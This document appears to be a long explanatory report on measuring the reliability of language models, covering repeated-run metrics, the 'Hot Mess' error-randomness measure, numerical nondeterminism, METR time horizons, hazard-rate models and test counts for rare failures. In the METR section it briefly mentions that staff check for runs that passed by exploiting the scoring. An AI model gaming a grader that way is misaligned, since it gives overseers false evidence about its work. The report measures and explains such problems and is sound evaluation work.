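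The benefit of more thinking also depended on the type of question. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on question families that test arithmetic or following rules, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on those that test vision. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture, for example, can think for longer and still use the wrong number.

Some of the errors closely resemble the slip at the fifty-eighth figure. An automated review of the wrong answers found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple procedure on text, and the smallest models produced 111 of them. In 42 cases, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different one as its answer.

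GPT-6.2 Astra's 98.3% on the arithmetic and rule-following families is more relevant to keeping a ledger than its overall score, since most of the errors on the exam are visual. Neither figure can be applied to a long task, because each question needs only one reply.

### When different models fail the same question

Models rarely failed all four questions in a family, as they would tend to if they lacked the skill it tests. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on single questions was 93.8%, so its family score would be $0.938^4$, or 77.4%, if failures were unrelated. Its actual score was only slightly higher, at 80.5%. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question.

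Different models often had trouble with the same question. For example, 15 of the 18 models failed the same spatial puzzle. In question families that at least three models failed, the question with the most failed runs accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had landed on a question at random.

A flawed question could produce this pattern, because every model would give a sensible answer that the grader marks wrong. Kelly and colleagues had another model review the answers marked wrong, and it judged only about 3% of them to be possibly correct. The way they selected questions doesn't easily explain the pattern either, since each version in a family was included only if at least one model got it wrong.

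More likely, some detail of the wording or picture misleads many models at once. The review suggests two possible causes. In 16% of the failed cases, the error involved an object partly hidden or overlapped by another. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a well-known puzzle that the question had altered. A tester could check the first cause by moving the hidden object into view and asking the question again.

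Running the same question six times can show that a failure recurs, and running it on other models can suggest that the question contains a trigger. Without these runs, a tester who sees a single model fail one version and pass the other three could easily classify the failure as bad luck.

### How much of the error is random

*The Hot Mess of AI* condenses the distinction between sporadic and systematic errors into a single number. It starts from a standard result in statistics:

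$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose a coding task has one test, which the model's program passes with probability $p$. Each run scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the error is the average squared distance from 1. Only failures contribute, so the error is $1-p$. The average score is $p$, which is $1-p$ below the target of 1, so the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$. The variance of the scores around their average is $p(1-p)$. The squared bias and the variance add up to the error, $1-p$.

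The paper then divides the total variance by the total error, to find what share of the error is random. For tasks with a pass or fail result, this is

$$\text{random share} = \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)} = \frac{\text{pass}^1-\text{pass}^2}{1-\text{pass}^1}$$

where $p_i$ is the success rate on task $i$, and the pass^k values are averages over all tasks. The first of the two 90% models, which succeeds nine times in ten on every task, has a random share of 90%. The second, which always fails the same tasks, has a random share of zero.

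The formula also applies to other studies. With three runs of each task, pass@3 equals three times pass^1, minus three times pass^2, plus pass^3. Koc and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Astra therefore imply that its pass^2 is about 54% and the random share of its error is about 23%. Most of its failures on everyday tasks came from tasks it usually fails.

*The Hot Mess of AI* measured the random share for models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, usually with at least 30 runs per question. It used the squared version on coding tasks and a related formula on multiple-choice questions. The worked examples in the multiple-choice prompts also changed from run to run, so part of the variation in those results came from the input.

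Their main finding is that errors are more random on questions where models think for longer or take more actions. Hard questions need more thinking, so difficulty could explain this. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs of each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but errors in the longer half were more random. In contrast, telling a model to think for longer improved accuracy and, for most models, slightly reduced the random share of errors, which fits the results from Humanity's First Exam. A model that thinks for unusually long without being told to may be doing so because it is confused.

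*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer runs may end in more varied answers because of how the questions are built, rather than because of the models. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long argument can be found for nearly any of them. The comparison of halves can't rule this out, because both halves contain the same questions.

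The paper's term for the random share, "incoherence", has drawn more criticism. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a blogger called RobertM objects that the word suggests a confused system that pursues no goal, and that the number doesn't measure how often a system fails. The pass-or-fail formula supports the second point. For a single task, the random share equals $p$, so a program that passes 99.9% of the time counts as 99.9% incoherent, while a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent.

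One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. In its revised summary, the team uses "error incoherence" and explains that the term describes the make-up of the errors, not how often they occur. The team also describes the effect of model size as inconsistent. Larger models' errors were less random on easy questions, but on hard ones the random share stayed the same or rose. The objection to the name doesn't change the finding about longer thinking, but it limits what follows from it. The random share can grow even as random errors become less frequent, if systematic errors decline faster.

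### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the most obvious reason two runs differ. A developer can make the random draws repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random sequence. But as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed controls only the draws. Rounding can still change the probabilities slightly from run to run.

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

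Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared number formats under greedy decoding, across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy varied substantially between combinations in BF16 but hardly at all in a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits and needs twice the memory.

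Batch size can affect a model's output erratically. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B answered one prompt with greedy decoding, first alone and then in batches. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output differed from its output alone from the 58th token onward. In batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts, it matched exactly. A test of one prompt can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a larger batch need not cause a larger difference.

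Rounding is unlikely to change a digit to which the model gives a probability near 1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary across processors and batch sizes, and found the variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model gives the correct total a probability of 99.9%, rounding will not make a wrong total more likely than the correct one. But if "so" and "now" are about equally likely to come next in the model's thinking, rounding could easily change which one does, and two runs would then reach the addition with different contexts.

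Agents have further sources of variation. In Li and colleagues' tests, every run began with a fresh copy of the same database, but a language model played the customer, and its replies could differ from run to run. Claude Opus 5's pass^20 of 47.5% therefore depends on both the agent and the simulated customers. This may be the more useful figure for a company that plans to use the agent, because real customers vary too, but it doesn't isolate the model's own errors.

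### Why repeatable errors can still be unpredictable

Engineers can remove nearly all of this variation with greedy decoding and arithmetic that does not depend on the batch. Suppose a company does this, and its model always gives the same output for the same column of figures. The slip at the fifty-eighth figure would then happen every time for that column or never. If it happened, it would be a systematic error, but it could still be trigger-free, because no one could predict it from the column.

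If the model used to get one column in a thousand wrong, it may well still do so, but the errors will now depend on the column instead of the run. Changing the first figure from 12 to 13 could change the model's reasoning, and it might then avoid the old mistake or make a new one. An accounts department almost never adds up exactly the same column twice, so it would see about as many errors as before.

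Making a model's output deterministic would make it look much better in tests that repeat the same input. A model that succeeds nine times in ten on every task has a pass^4 of 66%. If it instead gave the same output every time and was right on 90% of the tasks, its pass^4 would rise to 90%, although it would do no more work correctly. Its pass@4 would fall from 99.99% to 90%, because a second attempt would only repeat the first. Voting would not help either, because all the votes would be identical. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic output in general, treating variation as an essential part of how these models work.

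Deterministic output makes errors easier to investigate. An engineer can replay a failure exactly, then change the input one piece at a time until the failure disappears. It also helps teams that rerun a fixed set of tests after every change to their software, since any new failure must come from the change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* notes that teams running such tests often assume greedy decoding is reproducible. When it isn't, they can spend days looking for a fault in code that had nothing to do with the failure.

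To measure how reliable a deterministic model is, testers have to vary the input, as Kelly and colleagues did with their families of questions. Running the model a thousand times on the same column would give them no more information than running it once, so they would need a thousand different columns.

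## Time horizons and how the risk of failure changes during a task

Repeated runs show how reliable a model is on tasks of the length tested. A company that tested a model on an hour's work and wants to give it a day's work also needs to know how fast reliability falls as tasks get longer. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit research organisation. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

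### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. The suite that METR used until autumn 2026 had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a second and a little over 20 hours. METR pays professionals to make timed attempts at the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), 29% of the tasks had no usable times, and METR used an expert's estimate instead.

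The model then attempts every task several times, with tools. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the usual number as six independent runs. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and staff check for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The curve passes through 50% at $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, $(t/h)^{\beta}$ equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples groups of similar tasks, individual tasks and runs at random from its data and refits the curve each time.

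In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, though fitting other reasonable curves raised this estimate by up to 100%.

The intervals are this wide because few of the tasks are very long, and a model that passes most of the tasks leaves few failures to fit the curve to. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue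 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction for the noise, which METR considers very uncertain, lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80% horizon to 1 hour 16 minutes.

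### A constant risk per minute

A model with an eight-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, but fewer of those that take sixteen. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) offers a simple explanation, in which the model has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human working time, whatever it has done so far. The chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure yet, is called the hazard rate, and here it is constant. The model would then have a 50% chance of getting through the first eight hours of a sixteen-hour task and a 25% chance of completing all of it.

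Success then falls in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon $h$ is the model's half-life:

$$S(t) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/h}$$

This has the same form as LeCun's formula, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Sinha and colleagues' calculation of task length therefore carries over, and the horizon $t_q$ at any other success rate $q$ is

$$t_q = h\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

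For 80% success, the formula gives 0.223 divided by 0.693, or 0.32 half-lives. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which is about the figure for Opus 4.6.

| Success required | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 10 minutes |
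| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1 minute |

The formula also implies that the 50% horizon must double about six times before the 99% horizon reaches the 50% horizon's current length. This would take between three and a half and four years at the seven-month doubling time that METR had measured when Ord wrote, or 22 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Ord explains the constant hazard by treating a long task as a chain of smaller ones, where failing any one fails the whole task. This would also mean that agents were bad at recovering from their mistakes. Judged by eye, the half-life curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal comparison.

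In Ord's analysis, people's success rates seemed to fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of 0.4% at twelve hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the value at six hours.) Their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the graph might combine people of different ability.

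### The evidence for a falling risk

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon is about 32% of the 50% horizon, but METR's figures give lower percentages. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, or 25%. For GPT-5, they were 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, or 18% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). For Opus 4.6, the figure is about 10%. The two older percentages are probably too low, because METR later corrected a fault in its fitting that had made the curves too shallow and most 80% horizons too short.

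Much of the gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons comes from failures on tasks that should have been very easy. METR refitted the curve as if the model had passed every run of every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on short tasks make the fitted logistic curve less steep, which can lengthen the estimated 50% horizon.

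A Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts wear out, allows the hazard to change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

$s$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if $\kappa$ is 1, rises with time if $\kappa$ is above 1, as in an ageing machine, and falls if $\kappa$ is below 1. Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton found $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. When $\kappa$ is 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

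Ord accepted the correction in 2026, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate declines as a task goes on. On this view, an agent that has worked for several hours without failing is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. This could happen if most failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach at the beginning.

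If two models have the same 50% horizon, the one whose hazard falls during a task succeeds more often on tasks longer than the horizon, but less often on shorter ones, than the one with a constant hazard. With a horizon of 12 hours, for example, a model with a constant hazard succeeds on 6% of 48-hour tasks, while a model with a falling hazard ($\kappa = 0.6$) succeeds on 20%. On ten-minute tasks, the constant-hazard model fails about 1% of the time and the other about 5%.

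### The same curve from a mixture of tasks

In a footnote to a 2025 paper, Ord warned that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty, and that averaging over them could make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Zhao developed this warning into a full objection to the revised view.

Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The hazard is constant within every task.

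| Length of task | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average success | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 91.7% | 70.9% | 54.5% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84.1% | 54.5% | 38.5% |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | 70.7% | 38.5% | 25.2% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25.2% | 12.5% |

The model's hourly chance of failure never falls during any single task, but the average across surviving runs does. That average is 29% in the first hour, 23% in the second and only 9% in the eighth. It falls because runs on hard tasks fail early, so by the fourth hour 92% of the surviving runs are on easy ones.

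Zhao simulated a wider mixture of tasks, all with constant hazards, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted $\kappa$ was 0.53, below Hamilton's range for the best models. Zhao also proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any METR-style logistic curve whose $\beta$ is at most 1, that is, any whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The curve for Opus 4.6 meets this condition. Tasks with rising hazards can produce the same curve if they differ enough in difficulty. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations, because they predict exactly the same curve.

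METR's tasks vary greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every one of these tasks, it would have passed all six runs on only about one in 64.

The time a task takes a human is a poor measure of how many chances a model has to fail. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for models and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If the hazard per minute were constant, a 30-minute task would carry 15 times the risk of a 2-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

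### What a second run adds

Running each task twice gives information that the average success rate lacks. In the table, the chance that both runs succeed on a one-hour task is 54.5%, the same as the chance that one run succeeds on a two-hour task. The chances are equal because, when the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run at the same difficulty. This equality holds for both hard and easy tasks, so it also holds for any mixture of them.

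If all one-hour tasks were equally difficult and the hazard really fell during each task, both runs would succeed only $0.709^2$, or 50.2%, of the time. At the other extreme, if every task either always succeeded or always failed, the figure would be 70.9%. The more the two runs agree, the more of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks. Zhao's general formula is

$$S_2(t) = S\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

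where $S(t)$ is the average success rate at length $t$ and $S_2(t)$ is the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed, which is pass^2 for tasks of that length. The exponent $k$ describes the hazard within a task, in the way that $\kappa$ describes the average curve. If $k$ is 1, the hazard is constant, and two runs are as risky as one run of a task twice as long. If $k$ is 2, the hazard rises, and two runs are as risky as one run of a task 1.4 times as long. If $k$ is 0.6, the hazard falls, and the factor is 3.2.

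The formula requires the two runs to be independent, and tasks of every length to have the same mixture of difficulty. Zhao applied it to METR's published runs, and no version of the main analysis clearly showed a falling hazard. In the newer of the two data sets, the basic analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten.

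Even a clear result would depend on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. METR never runs the same task at two lengths, so its two-hour tasks may be harder than its one-hour tasks from the first minute.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing a one-hour task, and a 20% chance of failing in each hour of a two-hour task. It completes 90% of the one-hour tasks and 64% of the two-hour ones. An analyst who treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task with another hour added will wrongly conclude that the risk of failure rises from 10% in the first hour to 29% in the second, when it is 20% in both. Zhao proves that analysts usually can't detect this mistake from records of whether each run succeeded, however many runs there are. As long as success falls with length, some account in which the early steps are equally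 hard in short and long tasks will fit the records perfectly.

### The same steps in a short task and a long one

To test the assumption, we need tasks with identical early steps and a record of whether each run was still correct at a fixed point. Zhao used the chain of small multiplications and additions from Raju and Netrapalli's experiments. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies its last result by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. A program can check every step. Zhao generated 100 chains of 48 steps and made a short version of each that stopped after step 24.

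Qwen3-8B, with thinking on, attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) on the short versions, and the same 24 steps right in 573 of 800 (72%) on the long versions. The short version did better for 65 of the chains, worse for 17, and the same for the other 18. Zhao repeated the comparison three times with new chains and different sampling settings, and the gap was between 9.5 and 14 percentage points each time.

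A second model, gpt-oss-20b, made almost no errors on the shorter chains, so Zhao gave it chains of 48 and 96 steps. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the 96-step chains. In 69 of the 800 long runs, the model gave no answer that the program could read, and Zhao counted these as failures. Counting them all as correct would still leave a gap of at least 22.8 points.

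For Qwen, the extra errors came mostly near the point where the short task would have ended. In one repeat experiment, the chance of an error in steps 19 to 24, given that the earlier steps were right, was 1.8% when the task stopped at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Task length made no difference on the first six steps.

The long task has longer lists than the short one and asks for more answers. To separate these two effects, Zhao gave the models the long lists but added a sentence asking for only the first half of the results. For Qwen, longer lists alone lowered success by 11.5 points, more than the full 9.5-point gap between the two tasks in that experiment, because the added sentence seemed to help slightly. Asking for more answers made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists accounted for about half of the gap and asking for more answers for about a third.

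The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen's prompt, which is very little for a current model. They may have made it harder to find the right entry, since more entries with similar numbers could draw attention away from it. But Qwen also wrote 1.42 times as many tokens when the lists were longer, so the errors may instead have come from the longer thinking.

In another test, Zhao gave Qwen the correct value at step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. Its error rate returned to about the level of the first 24 steps in a short task. Splitting long work into short pieces could therefore prevent many errors, if something outside the model can confirm each value passed from one piece to the next.

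These experiments also show how the risk per step changed within a run, without assuming anything about tasks of other lengths. If that risk stays level or falls, the chance of getting all 48 steps right should be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. Qwen's success rate over 48 steps was about 50 percentage points below that minimum in the first experiment. On chains of 96 steps, gpt-oss-20b was 13 points below the corresponding minimum. The second half was therefore riskier than the first for at least some of the chains. This agrees with the running-sum experiments, in which accuracy fell even when the history was correct, before self-conditioning could have any effect.

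Estimating the hazard from whole-task results exaggerated how fast it rose. Zhao got an estimate of about 7 for Qwen's $k$ in the first experiment when using only the final results of short and long chains, as an analyst of METR's data would have to. Following the steps within each long run gave an estimate of about 4.

This is direct evidence that the prefix assumption can fail, but it comes from two fairly small models doing one kind of arithmetic. If two-hour programming tasks begin with more files and longer instructions than one-hour tasks, METR's data could appear to show a rising hazard when the real cause is that longer tasks are harder from the start. METR could check this by using tasks that begin the same way and recording whether each run is still on course at a few fixed points.

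### Horizons at 99% and beyond

METR reports horizons only at 50% and 80%. It explains that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If the scoring were broken on three of the 228 tasks, a perfect model would still fail more than 1% of the full set.

A user can still extrapolate from the published figures, but the result depends almost entirely on which curve they choose. The table again assumes a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Its last row uses a $\beta$ of about 0.6, the slope implied by the two horizons for Opus 4.6.

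| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 52 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.9$ | 3 hours 24 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ | 1 hour 49 minutes | 37 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve | 1 hour 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

All four curves agree at 50%, but their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of more than 30. METR also tried a curve whose success rate never rises above 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. A model with such a ceiling has no 99.9% horizon, since it would fail too often on a task of any length.

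Even the 80% time horizons are disputed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concludes that they are about ten times too long, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A correction of that size would reduce Opus 4.6's 80% horizon to about 7 minutes, whereas the most favourable of METR's alternative curves puts it at more than two hours.

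The rate of improvement is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts, by contrast, raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates and expects the same at higher rates. If that is right, the 99% horizon is growing as fast as the 50% horizon, but users still don't know whether the 99% horizon is ten minutes or 19 seconds.

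A long time horizon is also weak evidence that a model can carry out long routine procedures reliably, because of how METR defines a task. METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share the work. Most of the work on a ledger would likewise count as a task of a minute or two, repeated for each invoice. A model with a horizon of a working week has about an even chance of finishing a connected project of that length, such as tracking down a fault in a complex program, but it may still make mistakes if it spends a week entering invoices.

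## How many tests it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose a company gives a model 500 old invoices to enter, and the model gets every one right. A model that gets one invoice in 500 wrong on average would still have a 37% chance of the same result. The company can conclude only that the model's failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends mainly on the number of tests.

### The rule of three

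Let $p$ be the chance that a run fails, and assume that it is the same for every run and that runs are independent. The chance of $n$ clean runs is then $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time, and treats anything higher as ruled out:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about −3. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

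$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 invoices without a failure, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about 0.6% of invoices. At the same confidence level, showing that it fails at most once in a thousand invoices takes 2,995 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails at most once in a million takes about three million. At 99% confidence, the once-in-a-thousand claim takes 4,603 runs.

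The 95% is the chance that the test catches a model with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand, not the chance that a model that passes is reliable. A model with that failure rate will still pass one time in twenty. If a company tries 20 prompts that all have this failure rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and the company will probably choose that one. It should then test the chosen prompt again on new invoices.

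Good models can also fail the test. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a tenth of the allowed failure rate, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs.

When there are $k$ failures, the tester instead looks for the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer would occur 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

| Failures seen | Limit on the failure rate | Runs needed to show one in 1,000 |
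|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,742 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,294 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | about 17,000 |

A single failure in 2,995 runs raises the limit from one in 1,000 to about one in 630. The tester then needs another 1,747 runs without a failure to bring the limit back to one in 1,000. The tester should choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who stops after 2,995 runs if none fail, but continues to 4,742 if one does, has a 7.6% chance, rather than 5%, of passing a model that fails once in 1,000 runs.

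### Lessons from cars and aircraft

Kalra and Paddock studied the same problem for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. They calculated how far the cars must travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate no higher than this, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

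The 8.8 billion figure relies on the normal distribution, and *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters little with 96 deaths, but people who test language models often see one failure or none. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, describe a framework from Anthropic that also uses normal intervals. For one failure in 1,000 runs, the usual normal formula gives a failure rate between −0.1% and 0.3%, whereas the exact binomial range is 0.003% to 0.56%. For no failures, the normal formula gives a rate of zero with no margin of error.

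Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considered much stricter targets at NASA. If a control program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, it runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the program, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about such software the same year, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

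The arithmetic carries over to language models, but the testing times often don't. A car on the road can't gather miles faster than it drives, but Butler and Finelli show that testing is much quicker for a program that receives few inputs in use and can process them rapidly. At a tenth of a second per test, testing to the one-in-a-billion target would take 31.7 years for a program that gets one input an hour, but only 16 days for one that gets one a month. They set such systems aside because flight software isn't like this, though much office work is. A company that closes 100 ledgers a month could run 3,000 old ones in parallel in a day. Checking the results may then take most of the time, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking can take longer than running the program.

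The objection to multiplying failure rates also applies to systems in which several versions of a program vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, a given pair would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the pair really failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Testers therefore have to measure how often a voting system fails by testing its final answers.

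### Targets for single steps

A target for a whole task implies a much stricter one for each step. If a task has $s$ steps, any wrong step spoils it, and the task may fail with probability at most $P$, then the per-step error rate must be at most

$$e = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{s} \approx \frac{P}{s}$$

Butler and Finelli use the same conversion. At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission has 360,000 inputs, so a target of one failure in a billion missions allows about 2.8 failures per million billion inputs. If one in a thousand 400-entry ledgers may contain an error, the limit is about one error per 400,000 entries.

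Scoring every entry does not reduce the number of ledgers needed to show that errors are rare, even though each ledger provides 400 results instead of one. The rule of three now requires about 1.2 million correct entries, which again means 2,995 ledgers.

Step scores help more when errors are common. If a model makes errors in 49 ledgers out of 50, a tester can barely tell from the pass rate whether a typical ledger has four errors or forty. Step scores also let a tester combine tasks of different lengths, for example by including 12,000 ledgers of 100 entries each. Combining them assumes that steps are as reliable in long tasks as in short ones, which the experiments of Serval and Zhao contradict. Suppose a tester measures only the first 200 entries of each ledger and finds one error per 400,000 entries. If the error rate is six times as high in the next 200, as it roughly was when Serval's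 model had to recognise duplicates, about 3.5 ledgers in a thousand will fail instead of one.

Counting wrong steps doesn't require knowing what triggers them, so this method works for errors that have no trigger, provided the tested steps are like those in real use.

### Runs that add little evidence

The rule of three assumes independent runs. Suppose a tester runs 30 ledgers 100 times each and sees no failures. If errors are purely sporadic and equally likely on every ledger, the 3,000 runs put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1%. If errors are systematic, the runs count as only 30 and the limit is 9.5%. A tester who doesn't know which kind of error to expect should run 3,000 different ledgers once each, because that measures the overall failure rate in both cases. Spreading the runs over several weeks also helps, since a server fault like the ones Anthropic described can affect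 every run on a given afternoon.

The ledgers must also resemble those in real work, because a model's failure rate can depend on the mix of inputs it receives, which software engineers call the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 90.9% of one set of reading questions correctly but only 55.2% of another. A user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix would get them 59% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two figures would be 89% and 85%.

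A rare kind of input can matter even more. If 1% of a company's invoices are German and a model always misreads them, it fails on 1% of real invoices. Testing the model only on domestic invoices won't reveal this, however many tests it passes. Drawing test cases at random from the company's own records makes the mix realistic, but a random sample contains few cases of anything rare. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's simulation of deployment has the same limit, since it uses realistic prompts but can't measure events below a certain frequency.

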